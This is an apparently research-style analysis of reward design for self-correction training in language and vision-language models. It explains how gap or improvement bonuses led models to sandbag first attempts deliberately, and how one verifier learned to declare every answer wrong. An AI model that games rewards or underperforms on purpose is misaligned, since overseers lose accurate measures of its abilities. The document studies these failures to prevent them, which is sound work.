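If the first answer kept its reward, the direct reward and the gap reward have equal weight, which is the case w = a in the general formula. Their sum, 2q₁ + max(0, 2q₂ − 2q₁), is twice the higher of the two scores, so a worse first answer cannot raise it if the final answer stays the same.

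The collapse would then need some other cause. If the reward didn't depend on the first answer, that answer could drift, and since most possible boxes miss the target, drift would tend to lower its IoU. Or the model may have drawn better final boxes after a bad first one, because an obvious mistake made it re-examine the image. But a fall almost to zero seems easier to explain if the first answer had lost its own reward, because every 0.1 taken off its IoU would then add 0.2 to the total reward.

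The coordinate and point scores don't affect this much. If the first answer were still rewarded for them, each reward would cancel against the reward for improving the same score, and the incentive would still come from IoU.

### When the final answer depends on the first

Holding the final answer fixed is a strong assumption. Without a reward for the first answer, the earlier threshold of one half applies here too, so a worse first answer increases the reward only if each unit of first-answer quality adds less than half a unit to the quality of the final answer.

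A model that copies its first answer is well above that threshold, and one that locates the part afresh is well below it. Suppose both end with an IoU of 0.7. The copier gets a reward of 1.4 and nothing for improvement, while a model that starts with a useless box gets 1.4 plus another 1.4 for improvement, twice the copier's total.

This model could probably disregard its first answer and start again. When asked for a single answer of boxes and points, with no criticism or revision, the original Qwen3-VL averaged an IoU of 0.724 on InstructPart. After training with the full reward, it averaged 0.754 when asked for a single answer and 0.756 with the whole procedure, so it evidently didn't need a first draft to give a good final answer. These scores compare outlines, which a separate program made from the boxes.

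### What the external baseline repairs

Under the full reward, when SAM3 scores 0.5, an honest first answer that scores 0.6 earns 2.8 and a bad one that scores 0.1 earns 2.0. If the first answer scores below 0.5, improvement is measured from SAM3's score instead, so making the first answer even worse doesn't increase the improvement reward and only reduces the direct reward for the first answer.

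Both parts of this arrangement are needed. As the last row of the table shows, an external baseline without a reward for the first answer limits the gain from a bad first answer to 0.2, but gives the model no incentive to improve on a useless box.

The protection also stops once the first answer beats SAM3. First answers of 0.5 and 0.6 both earn 2.8, so the first answer could fall back to SAM3's level without lowering the reward. On queries where SAM3 found nothing, the formula doesn't protect the first answer at any level. These cases can't have been rare, since SAM3 averaged 0.711 on the InstructPart test and the trained model ended up above it.

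Still, the first answers did not deteriorate, probably because the model came to copy them as its final answers. Once it did, a bad first answer meant a bad final answer too. Early in training, the model revised often and usually improved its answer. In one example, it shrank a box around a cat's torso to exclude the head and paws, which raised the IoU from 0.60 to 0.71. Later it revised less and less, and the scores of the first and final answers converged.

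So the model trained with a reward for improvement seldom improves its answer. The stage still helped somewhat in training. The average IoU on InstructPart was 0.756 with the self-criticism, the second answer and the improvement reward, and 0.740 without them.

A stronger external baseline protects first answers up to a higher score but makes the improvement reward harder to earn. If SAM3 scores 0.8 and the model improves from 0.6 to 0.7, the model gets no reward for the improvement. Mehrab and colleagues suggest a fixed constant as a more lenient baseline but didn't try it. By the same formulas, a constant of 0.5 would give the first row of the table for every query, including those where SAM3 fails.

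### Poor first answers can have another cause

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to draw a box, look at the box on the image and refine it twice. They first had it imitate example corrections, which in their initial approach started from correct boxes they had randomly displaced. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model drew poor first boxes, a behavior they called "step-0 sandbagging".

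They traced the problem to imitation. The examples began with bad boxes, so the model learned to begin with them too. The problem went away when they built the examples from the model's own mistakes. The reward may also have contributed, because some of their early experiments used one with an improvement term, and the paper doesn't say whether those were the runs with the problem. Imitation can't explain the collapse that Mehrab and colleagues saw, because their training had no imitation stage.

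In their final design, Tripathy and Krishnan rewarded the last box's IoU and, with a small weight, correct formatting. They again applied the reward to the whole output, including the first box. After training, 79.4 per cent of first boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with 79.6 per cent for the original model. Training both answers on a shared reward therefore didn't damage the first answers when the reward didn't subtract the first box's IoU.

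### Similar bonuses without a collapse

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, derived the incentive for answers that are simply right or wrong. Their model answers a question about a video, decides whether to examine more frames, and answers again. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, ρ the share of wrong answers that the second look repairs, and δ the share of right answers that it spoils. The expected improvement is

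ρ − (ρ + δ)a

The expected improvement falls as first answers get better. With ρ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.22 when 10 per cent of first answers are right and 0.07 when 60 per cent are.

The comparison run rewarded a correct final answer, added a bonus c for correcting a wrong first answer, and credited every token with the total. First-answer accuracy hardly changed. It went from 60.4 to 60.3 per cent on one video benchmark, stayed at 65.9 on another, and went from 58.3 to 57.9 on a third. Final accuracy rose on all three.

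The absence of a collapse is what the formula would lead one to expect. With this reward, each unit of first-answer accuracy is worth

1 − δ − (1 + c)ρ

For the same repair and spoiling rates and a bonus of 1, that is 0.45, so the model still gains from being right the first time. The bonus would have to exceed 2.8 before the model gained more from being wrong first. Lin and colleagues specify only that c is positive, but the low repair rate is a plausible reason why first answers didn't collapse, because a model that often fails to fix its mistakes has less to gain from making them. Even on questions where this model fetched new frames, it repaired only about 27 per cent of its errors.

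They also tried crediting the first answer only for its own correctness. First-answer accuracy on the first benchmark then rose from 60.3 to 61.0 per cent, a small difference for an experiment with one run per configuration.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Feedback*, change how credit is assigned more thoroughly. They sample one first answer per prompt, then eight revisions of it, and train only on the revisions. Each revision gets a bonus, weighted by 5, for its relative improvement over the first answer. Because all eight revisions share the same first answer and its tokens get no credit, no sample can earn more by starting badly.

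They argue that the model didn't degrade its first answers to inflate the bonus, because the average improvement stayed modest. The model's accuracy when it answers only once is better evidence. On a standard set of object descriptions, 87.6 per cent of its single answers had an IoU of at least 0.5, compared with 85.9 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 84.7 per cent for the original model. First answers improved even with a large improvement bonus, which wasn't applied to the tokens that set the baseline.

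*Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) uses a reward much like the one that may have caused the collapse. It trains models to check and correct the output of vision tools. For location, it rewards the final IoU plus any improvement over the initial box, with no reward for the initial box and no external baseline. A final IoU of 0.7 earns 0.8 if the initial IoU was 0.6, but 1.3 if it was 0.1.

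Some of the initial boxes come from a separate object detector, which may limit the danger. However, the model still chooses what the detector looks for. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 67.9 per cent across several image benchmarks, compared with 66.8 per cent for an earlier tool-using model of the same size. But these benchmarks score only final answers, so a model that draws a useless box before a good one would score just as well.

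## Self-correction: paying for a better second attempt

A language model solving a mathematics problem or writing code can make a first attempt, receive an instruction to look for mistakes, and then make a second attempt in a separate turn. Several research groups have trained models to correct themselves this way, using bonuses much like the one that caused the image model's collapse. But separate turns make it easy to give each attempt its own credit, and where researchers did so, first attempts have mostly improved.

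### A bonus ten times the size of the reward

Google DeepMind developed SCoRe when language models were bad at correcting themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each MATH500 problem. Before the second attempt, they told the model that there might be an error in its first answer, but not whether there was one. The model got 52.6 per cent of the problems right on the first attempt and 41.4 per cent on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 per cent of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 per cent.

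Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt didn't teach the model to correct itself. Both attempts got better, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy can score as well as real self-correction, so the reward didn't favor self-correction.

Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for progress. Each attempt scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for the first attempt is its score, r₁. The reward for the second is its score, r₂, plus a bonus of 10(r₂ − r₁).

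| First attempt, second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The sum is 11r₂ − 9r₁, so a model trained to maximise it would have a strong incentive to get the first attempt wrong. A model that wrote nonsense first and then solved 60 per cent of the problems from scratch would average 6.6 per problem. Kumar and colleagues' final model got 60.0 per cent right at the first attempt and 64.4 per cent at the second, which averages about 1.7.

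So the trained model had passed up most of the reward that the formula offered, and its first attempts had improved by 7.4 points.

### Why the first attempts improved

The explanation, given in an appendix, is that Kumar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 in all their main experiments, so each attempt received credit only for its own reward. The first attempt's tokens were trained on r₁ alone and received no credit for the bonus, which came one turn later.

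The second attempt's tokens were trained on 11r₂ − 10r₁. The first attempt was already fixed text at that point, so −10r₁ served as a baseline that affected the variance of the update but not its average. On average, the bonus therefore had the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. It gave the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and to the penalty for drifting from the original model, without training the model to do worse on the first attempt.

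A right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was wrong (11 rather than 0) or right (1 rather than −10). Kumar and colleagues explain the bonus a little differently, as emphasising the cases where the second attempt changes a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

Their ablations fit this account. Removing the bonus left first-attempt accuracy at 60.0 per cent but lowered second-attempt accuracy from 64.4 to 62.6 per cent. A model trained only on single attempts reached 61.8 per cent on the first attempt, so learning to self-correct may have slightly lowered first-attempt accuracy, though that 1.8-point difference is nine problems out of 500.

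Self-correction improved mostly because the model learned to leave right answers alone. The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second rose from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

The results for code were less favourable to the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall is two problems and could easily be chance. Still, training did not improve the first attempt, even though the model solved 13 more problems on the second. The elevenfold weight on second attempts and a stronger penalty on changing the first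 attempt could each have contributed to this difference.

### The run with a discount of 0.8

The same appendix describes a run in which the first attempt did get credit for later rewards. Kumar and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.8 and the bonus weight to 1, and the model again learned to repeat its first answer.

This run might look like evidence that sharing the credit is harmless to first attempts, but its bonus was too small to test that. The first attempt's return was

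r₁ + 0.8 · [r₂ + (r₂ − r₁)] = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

A right first attempt still raises this return, even if the second attempt stays the same. With the usual bonus weight of 10, the return would have been 8.8r₂ − 7r₁, which would have rewarded a wrong first attempt. Kumar and colleagues don't describe a run with that combination, so the evidence that the zero discount protected SCoRe's first attempts comes from the form of the update and from what happened to other models whose first attempts did get credit for the gap.

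### A verifier that always found fault

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the same safeguard and also tested what happened without it. The model answers a mathematics problem, writes a check of its answer, and tries again only if the check concludes that the answer is wrong. The second answer earns a bonus proportional to its improvement over the first. The update doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier turns, which the paper describes as a discount of zero between turns.

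On MATH500, averaged over 32 samples, the first-attempt accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 53.2 to 62.2 per cent, and its final answers reached 65.2 per cent. The same model reached 61.6 per cent at the first attempt when trained on single attempts, and 61.9 per cent when trained with the paper's own version of SCoRe.

The progress bonus itself made little difference. Adding it raised final accuracy from 64.7 to 65.2 per cent in one configuration and lowered it from 64.7 to 64.4 per cent in another. This is roughly what we would expect if the subtracted score is only a variance-reducing baseline for the second attempt.

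When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards flow back, the verdicts collapsed. The model declared every answer wrong, including all the right ones.

The rewards explain why. A correct verdict earns 1, and so does each right answer. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right and q the chance that a second one would be. A verdict of "right" ends the exchange and earns p on average. A verdict of "wrong" earns 1 − p for the verdict and leads to another attempt worth q. If the second attempt is about as good as the first, the total is

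(1 − p) + p = 1

which is at least as much as p. (The improvement bonus averages zero in that case.) With p at 0.6, a model that always says "wrong" gets 1 per problem after the first answer, and one that always says "right" gets 0.6.

The collapse affected the verdict, not the first answer, so it isn't a case of a falling baseline. But the cause is similar, since credit for a later turn trained the model to do an earlier task badly. The problem didn't appear in tokens that received credit only for their own task.

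### A gap reward credited to both attempts

CoCoS, a method for small code-writing models, has no such boundary between the turns. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, give each pair of attempts a single reward and use it to train the tokens of both. With two attempts the reward is

(r₂ − r₁) + g·r₁ = r₂ − (1 − g)r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) that the first and second attempts pass, and g is a number the designer chooses.

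At g = 0, the reward is just the gap. Cho and colleagues report that training with this reward increased the gap, "often by deliberately decreasing" r₁. Their evidence, a set of learning curves, shows a learned tendency but not intent.

At g = 1, only the second attempt counts. The two attempts became closely tied, as in ordinary training at Google DeepMind, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. At g = 2, training became unstable. Cho and colleagues settled on g = 0.5.

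That value leaves part of the bad incentive in place, because a wrong first attempt followed by a right one earns a reward of 1, while two right attempts earn 0.5. Even so, the main model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, improved on both attempts at MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 9.0 to 45.0 per cent, and its second-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2 to 54.2 per cent.

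The starting figure probably exaggerates the rise. Before the reinforcement learning, Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on other code so that its output would be easy to run. Before that fine-tuning, the model got 43.8 per cent of first attempts right when the prompt included three worked examples. Much of the rise to 45.0 per cent may therefore come from recovering a skill that the fine-tuning had disrupted.

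Recovery can't explain everything, though. A Llama model with about a billion parameters scored 27.6 per cent with worked examples and 10.4 after the fine-tuning, and CoCoS raised its first-attempt score to 57.2. Cho and colleagues also tested three models on two other sets of problems that they hadn't used for training. First-attempt scores rose in five of the six comparisons and fell by 1.1 points in the sixth.

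### Why a half-bad incentive did no visible harm

The likely reason is that these small models hardly revise their first answers. Cho and colleagues measured how much of the text had changed when the second answer was wrong. The original Qwen model had changed almost nothing in 93 per cent of these cases, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Llama model left its answer unchanged 99 per cent of the time.

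If the second answer copies the first, r₂ equals r₁ and the reward becomes

r₁ − 0.5r₁ = 0.5r₁

A better first attempt then increases the reward. If each unit of first-attempt quality adds s units to the second attempt, this happens when s is greater than 1 − g. That threshold is 0.5 at the chosen setting and 1 at g = 0, where even a model that copies its first attempt perfectly gets no extra reward for improving it.

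The published figures give a rough estimate of s. At the start of the reinforcement learning, the Qwen model changed none of its right first answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 1 per cent of its wrong ones, so the first answer almost completely determined whether the second was right. After training, 96 per cent of right first answers stayed right and the model corrected 20 per cent of wrong ones. The difference, 0.76, is still above the threshold. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of the first attempt, because the model is likely to get a hard problem wrong both times whatever its first attempt looks like.

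The trained model could still have done much better by deliberately failing every first attempt and then solving 45 per cent of problems from scratch. Counting each program as passing all its tests or none, it would have averaged 0.45, whereas its actual results average 0.32. But gradient training moves in small steps, and when a model starts with a habit of copying, the steps that raise the reward improve both answers together. To benefit from a bad first attempt, the model would first have to learn to ignore it. Training lowers s by making the model better at revising, and a longer run or a more capable model could cross the threshold.

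### Two meanings of "discount"

Cho and colleagues call g a discount factor, but it is the share of the first attempt's score that they add back to the gap. A conventional discount factor reduces the credit that an early action gets for later rewards, and they acknowledge that they use theirs differently. They also describe SCoRe as the case where the discount factor equals 0. This does not mean that SCoRe used the setting at which CoCoS failed, because SCoRe's discount factor and g have different functions.

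The table shows what each number does to the credit for the first attempt.

| Value of the "discount" | Kumar and colleagues, bonus weight 10 | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r₁ | r₂ − r₁ |
| 0.5 | 5.5r₂ − 4r₁ | r₂ − 0.5r₁ |
| 1 | 11r₂ − 9r₁ | r₂ |

Raising the discount makes a good first attempt less rewarding in SCoRe (middle column) and more rewarding in CoCoS (right-hand column). A discount of 0 is therefore the safest setting in SCoRe and the most dangerous in CoCoS, and a setting borrowed from one paper for the other would have the opposite of the intended effect.

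### A small bonus that ruined first attempts

In code generation, the clearest report of first attempts getting worse is *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 vision-language model to write a Python program that reproduces a chart it is shown. The system runs the program and returns either the resulting picture or an error message, and the model then revises its code.

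One series of experiments used GRPO with a single advantage for both turns. The reward was the second attempt's score, between 0 and 1, plus a fixed bonus whenever that score beat the first attempt's. Some runs also rewarded the first attempt directly. The table gives average scores out of 100 for chart type, layout, text and colours, and the share of charts that the second attempt improved.

| What the reward added to the second attempt's score | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved |
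|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Bonus of 0.3 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 77.1% |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7% |
| Bonus of 0.1 and half the first attempt's score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With a bonus of only 0.1, first attempts scored 15 points lower than without one, and 64.5 per cent of the first programs ran, down from 91.8 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the model's first attempts had scored 75.2, so training made them worse in absolute terms. Second attempts scored about the same as in the run without a bonus.

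Tang and colleagues write that the model was "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". But as in the other cases, the scores establish only that the model learned a tendency, not whether it had a plan.

Imitation can't explain why the first attempts got worse. Tang and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which the second attempt was better than the first, which could have taught it to start badly. But the run without a bonus had the same initial training, and its first attempts improved.

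The way GRPO scales rewards probably explains why so small a bonus had such an effect and why larger ones didn't do more damage. Suppose all eight samples for a chart end with equally good second attempts, and two of them also earn the bonus. The rewards then differ only by the bonus, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.1 produces the same advantages as one of 0.5. When the first attempt earns no reward of its own, even a tiny bonus can determine which samples become more likely.

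The bonus also didn't grow with the size of the improvement. The first attempt only had to be worse than the second, which may be why the model's first-attempt scores fell but stayed well above zero. The image model's bonus did grow with the improvement, and its first-answer scores fell almost to zero.

### Rewarding the first attempt as well

Adding half of the first attempt's score to the reward stopped the decline. First-attempt scores reached 85.0, the highest in the series. But the model also stopped correcting itself. It repeated its first program in 55.6 per cent of cases, and among charts drawn successfully in both attempts, the average score changed by −0.03 points.

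The formula still gave the model an incentive to do slightly worse on its first attempt, but the model didn't learn to exploit it. Lowering the first attempt's score by 0.05 reduces the direct reward by 0.025 and can earn the bonus of 0.1. Any drop smaller than 0.2 raises the total reward if it earns the bonus.

A plausible reason is that failures that increase the total reward had become hard to find by chance. When the first attempt's score doesn't count, any program that crashes lowers the baseline without reducing the reward, and crashes happen often enough for training to reinforce them. Once that score counts for half, a crash that takes it from 0.85 to about 0.1 loses nearly 0.4 in reward to gain 0.1. Only small, controlled flaws still increase the total, and the model would have to produce them and then fix them reliably, which a more capable model might manage.

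### Training only the second attempt

Tang and colleagues found another way to teach self-correction. For each chart, they sampled one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and trained only on the revisions. Liu and colleagues use the same arrangement in *From Failure to Feedback*.

First attempts still improved, from 75.2 to 79.8, even though the update never trained them directly. The second attempt improved 14.4 per cent of charts and made 8.4 per cent worse. Tang and colleagues then trained both attempts in a second stage on the second attempt's score alone, with no bonus. First attempts reached 83.7 and second attempts 86.0, the best result in the comparison, and the model kept some of its ability to revise. Reversing the stages didn't work because, after training both attempts together, the model repeated itself so often that it explored few revisions.

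*ScRPO* (2025) separates the two attempts further. It collects wrong solutions in a pool and later gives them back to the model with an instruction to reflect on the error and answer again. The reward depends on whether the new answer is right and is credited only to the reflection. By then the failed attempt is part of the prompt, so the tokens that produced it can't be rewarded for making it worse.

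Leaving the first attempt out of the update removes the incentive to make it worse, but training the second attempt can still change the first because both use the same weights. Cho and colleagues trained a comparison model, Turn-RL, only on its second attempts, using fixed samples as the first attempts. The Qwen version's first-attempt score on MBPP rose to 46.4 per cent, slightly above the 45.0 per cent of CoCoS.

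On ODEX, a set of 439 problems not used in training, the same model's first attempts fell from 21.2 to 10.9 per cent, while its second attempts rose from 20.5 to 24.6 per cent. The Llama version's first attempts on HumanEval fell from 15.2 to 8.5 per cent, but its second attempts fell by the same amount.

On ODEX, Turn-RL halved the baseline and produced a large gap, even though its update gave the first attempt no credit for the gap. Training on revisions probably changed the shared weights in ways that hurt first attempts on unfamiliar problems. A developer who saw only the two accuracies couldn't tell this from sandbagging encouraged by the reward, and changing the reward wouldn't necessarily fix it.

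### Holding the first attempt in place

A penalty on changes to the first attempt should limit both kinds of damage. SCoRe uses one in its first training stage, where the reward depends only on the second attempt. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities for first attempts move away from the original model's. Its weight is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary drift penalty that applies throughout. The second stage drops the strong penalty and trains both attempts with the progress bonus.

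Cho and colleagues describe the strong penalty as a way to keep the model from making its first attempt worse to widen the gap. Kumar and colleagues give a different purpose. They wanted the model to learn to revise before it started repeating itself, and they kept first attempts fixed so that all the learning would go into second attempts.

The ablations support their account. A model that skipped the first stage, and so never had the strong penalty, still got 59.2 per cent of its first attempts right, well above the original 52.6. Its second attempts reached only 61.4 per cent instead of 64.4. So the penalty seems to have mattered mainly for learning to revise.

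When Cho and colleagues tried this first stage on small models, training collapsed. The drift penalty on the Qwen model's first attempts grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. They suggest that copying was again the cause. If the second answer is nearly identical to the first, the reward pushes the model to change text that it is penalized for changing.

They tested this by fine-tuning a version of the Qwen model to give a second answer that differed from its first. That version trained without collapsing even at a penalty weight of 0.25. Removing the penalty also prevented the collapse in the original Qwen model, but not in the Llama model, which failed with or without the penalty. Cho and colleagues think the Llama model received rewards too rarely to learn from them, since this training rewarded only programs that passed every test.

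Small size alone doesn't make the method fail. The version of SCoRe in *PAG* also used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the model's first and second attempts both improved. That model had already learned to follow instructions and was solving mathematics problems, so it may have revised its answers more readily from the start.

Even when a drift penalty works, it resists every change to the first attempt, including improvements, so keeping it strong throughout training leaves first attempts close to the original model's. SCoRe avoids this by relaxing the penalty in the second stage, where the zero discount still prevents the bonus from being credited to the first attempt.

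### A progress reward with an unmeasured baseline

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge. It trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it in one output. As with the image model, GRPO gives the whole output a single advantage, so the first program's tokens get credit for later progress.

The reward has several parts. A correctly formatted output earns 1, and a final program that passes all its tests earns 0.5. An improvement term adds at most 0.25 and is negative for answers that get worse or stay wrong. If the final program is correct, an efficiency term adds 1 divided by the number of reflections. The efficiency term also includes the improvement in test score, scaled down when there are many reflections.

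With one reflection, the published settings give these totals:

Wrong, then right: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 3.75
Right, then right: 1 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 1 + 0 = 2.51

Under Jiang and colleagues' formula, an output earns about 1.24 more if its first program fails every test and its second passes them all than if its first program is already correct. Most of the difference comes from the efficiency term, which they added to discourage wasted reflection. They write, however, that the best rewards go to outputs whose first program is already correct.

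An honest mistake is still a disadvantage unless the model is good at repairs. If the second program also fails, the total reward is 0.75, so a wrong first program earns an average of 0.75 plus 3 times the probability of a repair. That exceeds 2.51 only if the model repairs more than about 59 per cent of its failures. A model that could have solved the problem the first time would easily exceed that rate, because it would only have to write down the solution it had held back.

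Training raised the model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, from 37.75 to 52.21 per cent with a single program per problem. Accuracy was 39.19 per cent after training without the improvement term, so rewarding progress seems to have helped.

However, Jiang and colleagues measured those single programs without the prompt they used in training. They explain that the model reflects only when that prompt is present and otherwise answers normally. A model could therefore write good programs without the prompt and still write poor first programs when the prompt states that a revision will follow. With the prompt, the final programs scored 54.12 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how good the first ones were.

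The length of the model's reasoning bears on this indirectly. On HumanEval, it averaged 1,743 tokens with the training prompt and 2,701 without it. Jiang and colleagues interpret the shorter reasoning as more efficient, and the high final scores are consistent with that. But we would also expect shorter reasoning from a model that puts less effort into a draft it can fix later. Scoring the first programs in the reflection mode, with the training prompt, would distinguish the two explanations.

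## Reasoning before prediction: a baseline that drops out of the update

An improvement reward can also compare two predictions of the same text, one made after some written reasoning and one made without it. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, uses such a reward in the last phase of pretraining, when a language model is still learning to predict ordinary text. One network writes a short chain of reasoning, called a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward is how much the thought raised the log-probability of the actual next token.

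A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. It is 0 for certainty and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so −1 means about 37 per cent and −2 about 14 per cent. The reward is

r = log p(true token | text, thought) − log p̄(true token | text)

The first term comes from the current network and the second from a lagged baseline. The baseline is a copy of the network that receives no thought as input, and its weights are a slowly updated average of the network's past weights.

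This design looks like it could go wrong. If the network became worse at predicting without a thought, the copy would gradually get worse too, and every thought would appear more useful.

### The algorithm step by step

1. Copy the network's starting weights to make the baseline.
2. Pick one token at random from each document in the batch. From the text before that token, have the network write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.
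3. Have the baseline copy score the true token once, without a thought.
4. Have the current network score the same token after each of the 16 thoughts.
5. Subtract the baseline's score from each of those scores, which gives 16 rewards.
6. Subtract the average of the 16 rewards from each reward and multiply by 16/15. The result is the thought's advantage.
7. Make the tokens of thoughts with positive advantages more likely and the tokens of the others less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change. Treat the rewards as constants, and train nothing except the thought tokens.
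8. Set the baseline's weights to 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the network's new ones.

The decay is 0.999. Hatamizadeh and colleagues want the copy to stay close enough to the network for a useful comparison, but keep it "intentionally lagged to mitigate reward hacking". They argue that a frozen copy would end up too far from the evolving network, and that a copy with no lag would make the reward collapse toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

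The second half of that argument is doubtful. An unlagged copy would be the same network predicting without first generating a thought, so the reward would be zero only if the thought made no difference to the prediction.

### Why the baseline cancels

The printed algorithm contains a simpler reason why the network can't benefit from a lower baseline. The calculation below follows from the steps above, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't make this argument.

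Let Sᵢ be the score of the true token after thought i, and let B be the baseline's score. The baseline copy scores the token once, in step 3, so B is the same for all 16 thoughts. Step 6 then removes it:

(Sᵢ − B) − (average of S − B) = Sᵢ − average of S

Suppose there are only two thoughts, and the true token scores −1 after the first and −2 after the second. With two samples, the multiplier in step 6 is 2.

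| | Baseline −3 | Baseline −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first thought | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reward for the second thought | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average reward | 1.5 | 0 |
| Advantage of the first thought | +1 | +1 |
| Advantage of the second thought | −1 | −1 |

The thoughts look far more useful against the baseline of −3, but the update is identical. This update therefore doesn't reinforce lowering the baseline, and the lag can't be what prevents the network from learning to lower it. Training would produce the same network with a frozen copy, an unlagged copy or no copy at all.

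This is stronger than the earlier result about variance baselines, because B doesn't change any single update, rather than just leaving the average update unchanged. B would still drop out if we divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, because shifting all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change their spread. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out the same property in GRPO, where differences between questions cancel within each group.

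An unlagged copy would also need the stop-gradient in step 7, which keeps the update from pushing the unassisted prediction down directly.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four decays, 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995, on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averaged 38.8, 39.2, 39.5 and 39.2 per cent on their benchmarks. They describe this as a bell-shaped curve with a clear peak at 0.999. But by the calculation, the decay can't affect the trained network if the code follows the printed algorithm, so the differences would have to come from chance, such as which thoughts the network happened to sample. Chance is a plausible explanation because the scores span only 0.7 points and there is only one figure per setting. It is also possible that the code does something the printed algorithm leaves out.

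They also answer the worry that a model could game the reward by making its baseline worse. They write that the baseline only follows the network, so the network would have to get worse first and would immediately lose reward. This holds if the network gets worse at everything, but the reward's first term measures only prediction with a thought. Suppose that score stays at −1 while the score without a thought falls from −1.5 to −3. The network loses nothing at first, and once the baseline catches up, the reward rises from 0.5 to 2. Their conclusion still holds, but because the baseline cancels out of the update, not because of the penalty they describe.

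### What the cancellation costs

Subtracting a baseline was meant to distinguish thoughts that improve the prediction from those that don't. Once the baseline cancels, the update compares thoughts only with each other.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. All four are negative, so the baseline copy predicts the token better without thinking than the network does after any of them. The fourth thought still gets an advantage of +0.33, and its probability rises from 25 to 29 per cent. They show that moving probability toward the least harmful thought raises the expected reward. But if we add 1 to every reward, so that all four thoughts help, the update stays the same, so it contains no information about whether the network should think at all.

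A designer who wanted to teach that could add an empty thought to the group as another sample. Because the copy and the network are nearly the same, the empty thought in the example would earn a reward of about 0, which is the best in the group. Good prediction without a thought would then count in favour of not thinking, instead of against every thought.

Something like this can happen without special design, because some thoughts are short. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded thoughts with the log-probability of a reference answer and subtracted only the average reward of the other samples. For the thought tokens, this gives the same advantage as RLP's, because of the factor of 16/15 in step 6. Unlike RLP, their method also trains the prediction of the answer directly.

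On competition mathematics with short answers, likelihood rewards raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 17.1 to 43.3 per cent when it always chose its most likely token. Ordinary rewards for right answers gave 42.7 per cent. When the model instead sampled its answers at random from its probabilities, ordinary rewards gave 41.4 per cent and likelihood rewards 34.7. So a model can learn useful reasoning from likelihood rewards with no unassisted baseline in the formula.

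On long mathematical proofs, the same model's average thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the model then predicted the proofs about as well as one fine-tuned without thoughts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the untrained model, shorter thoughts tended to go with higher scores for the same question. The shortest samples in a group therefore tended to get the highest advantages, which is probably why the thoughts began to shrink. The predictions got worse when the researchers added penalties that kept the thoughts long.

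The paper doesn't fully explain the result, and the direct training on answers may have contributed. But the gap between assisted and unassisted prediction seems to have closed here because the model stopped using the help, without any change to a baseline.

### When training can exploit a baseline

The calculation suggests a general condition for updates that treat the reward as a constant. Training can reward a model for lowering its baseline only if the baseline varies among the samples being compared and comes from outputs that get credit for the reward.

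The image model whose first answers collapsed met both requirements. SCoRe met only the first, because its discount was zero. The methods that trained only on eight revisions of a single first answer met neither requirement, and RLP does not meet them either.

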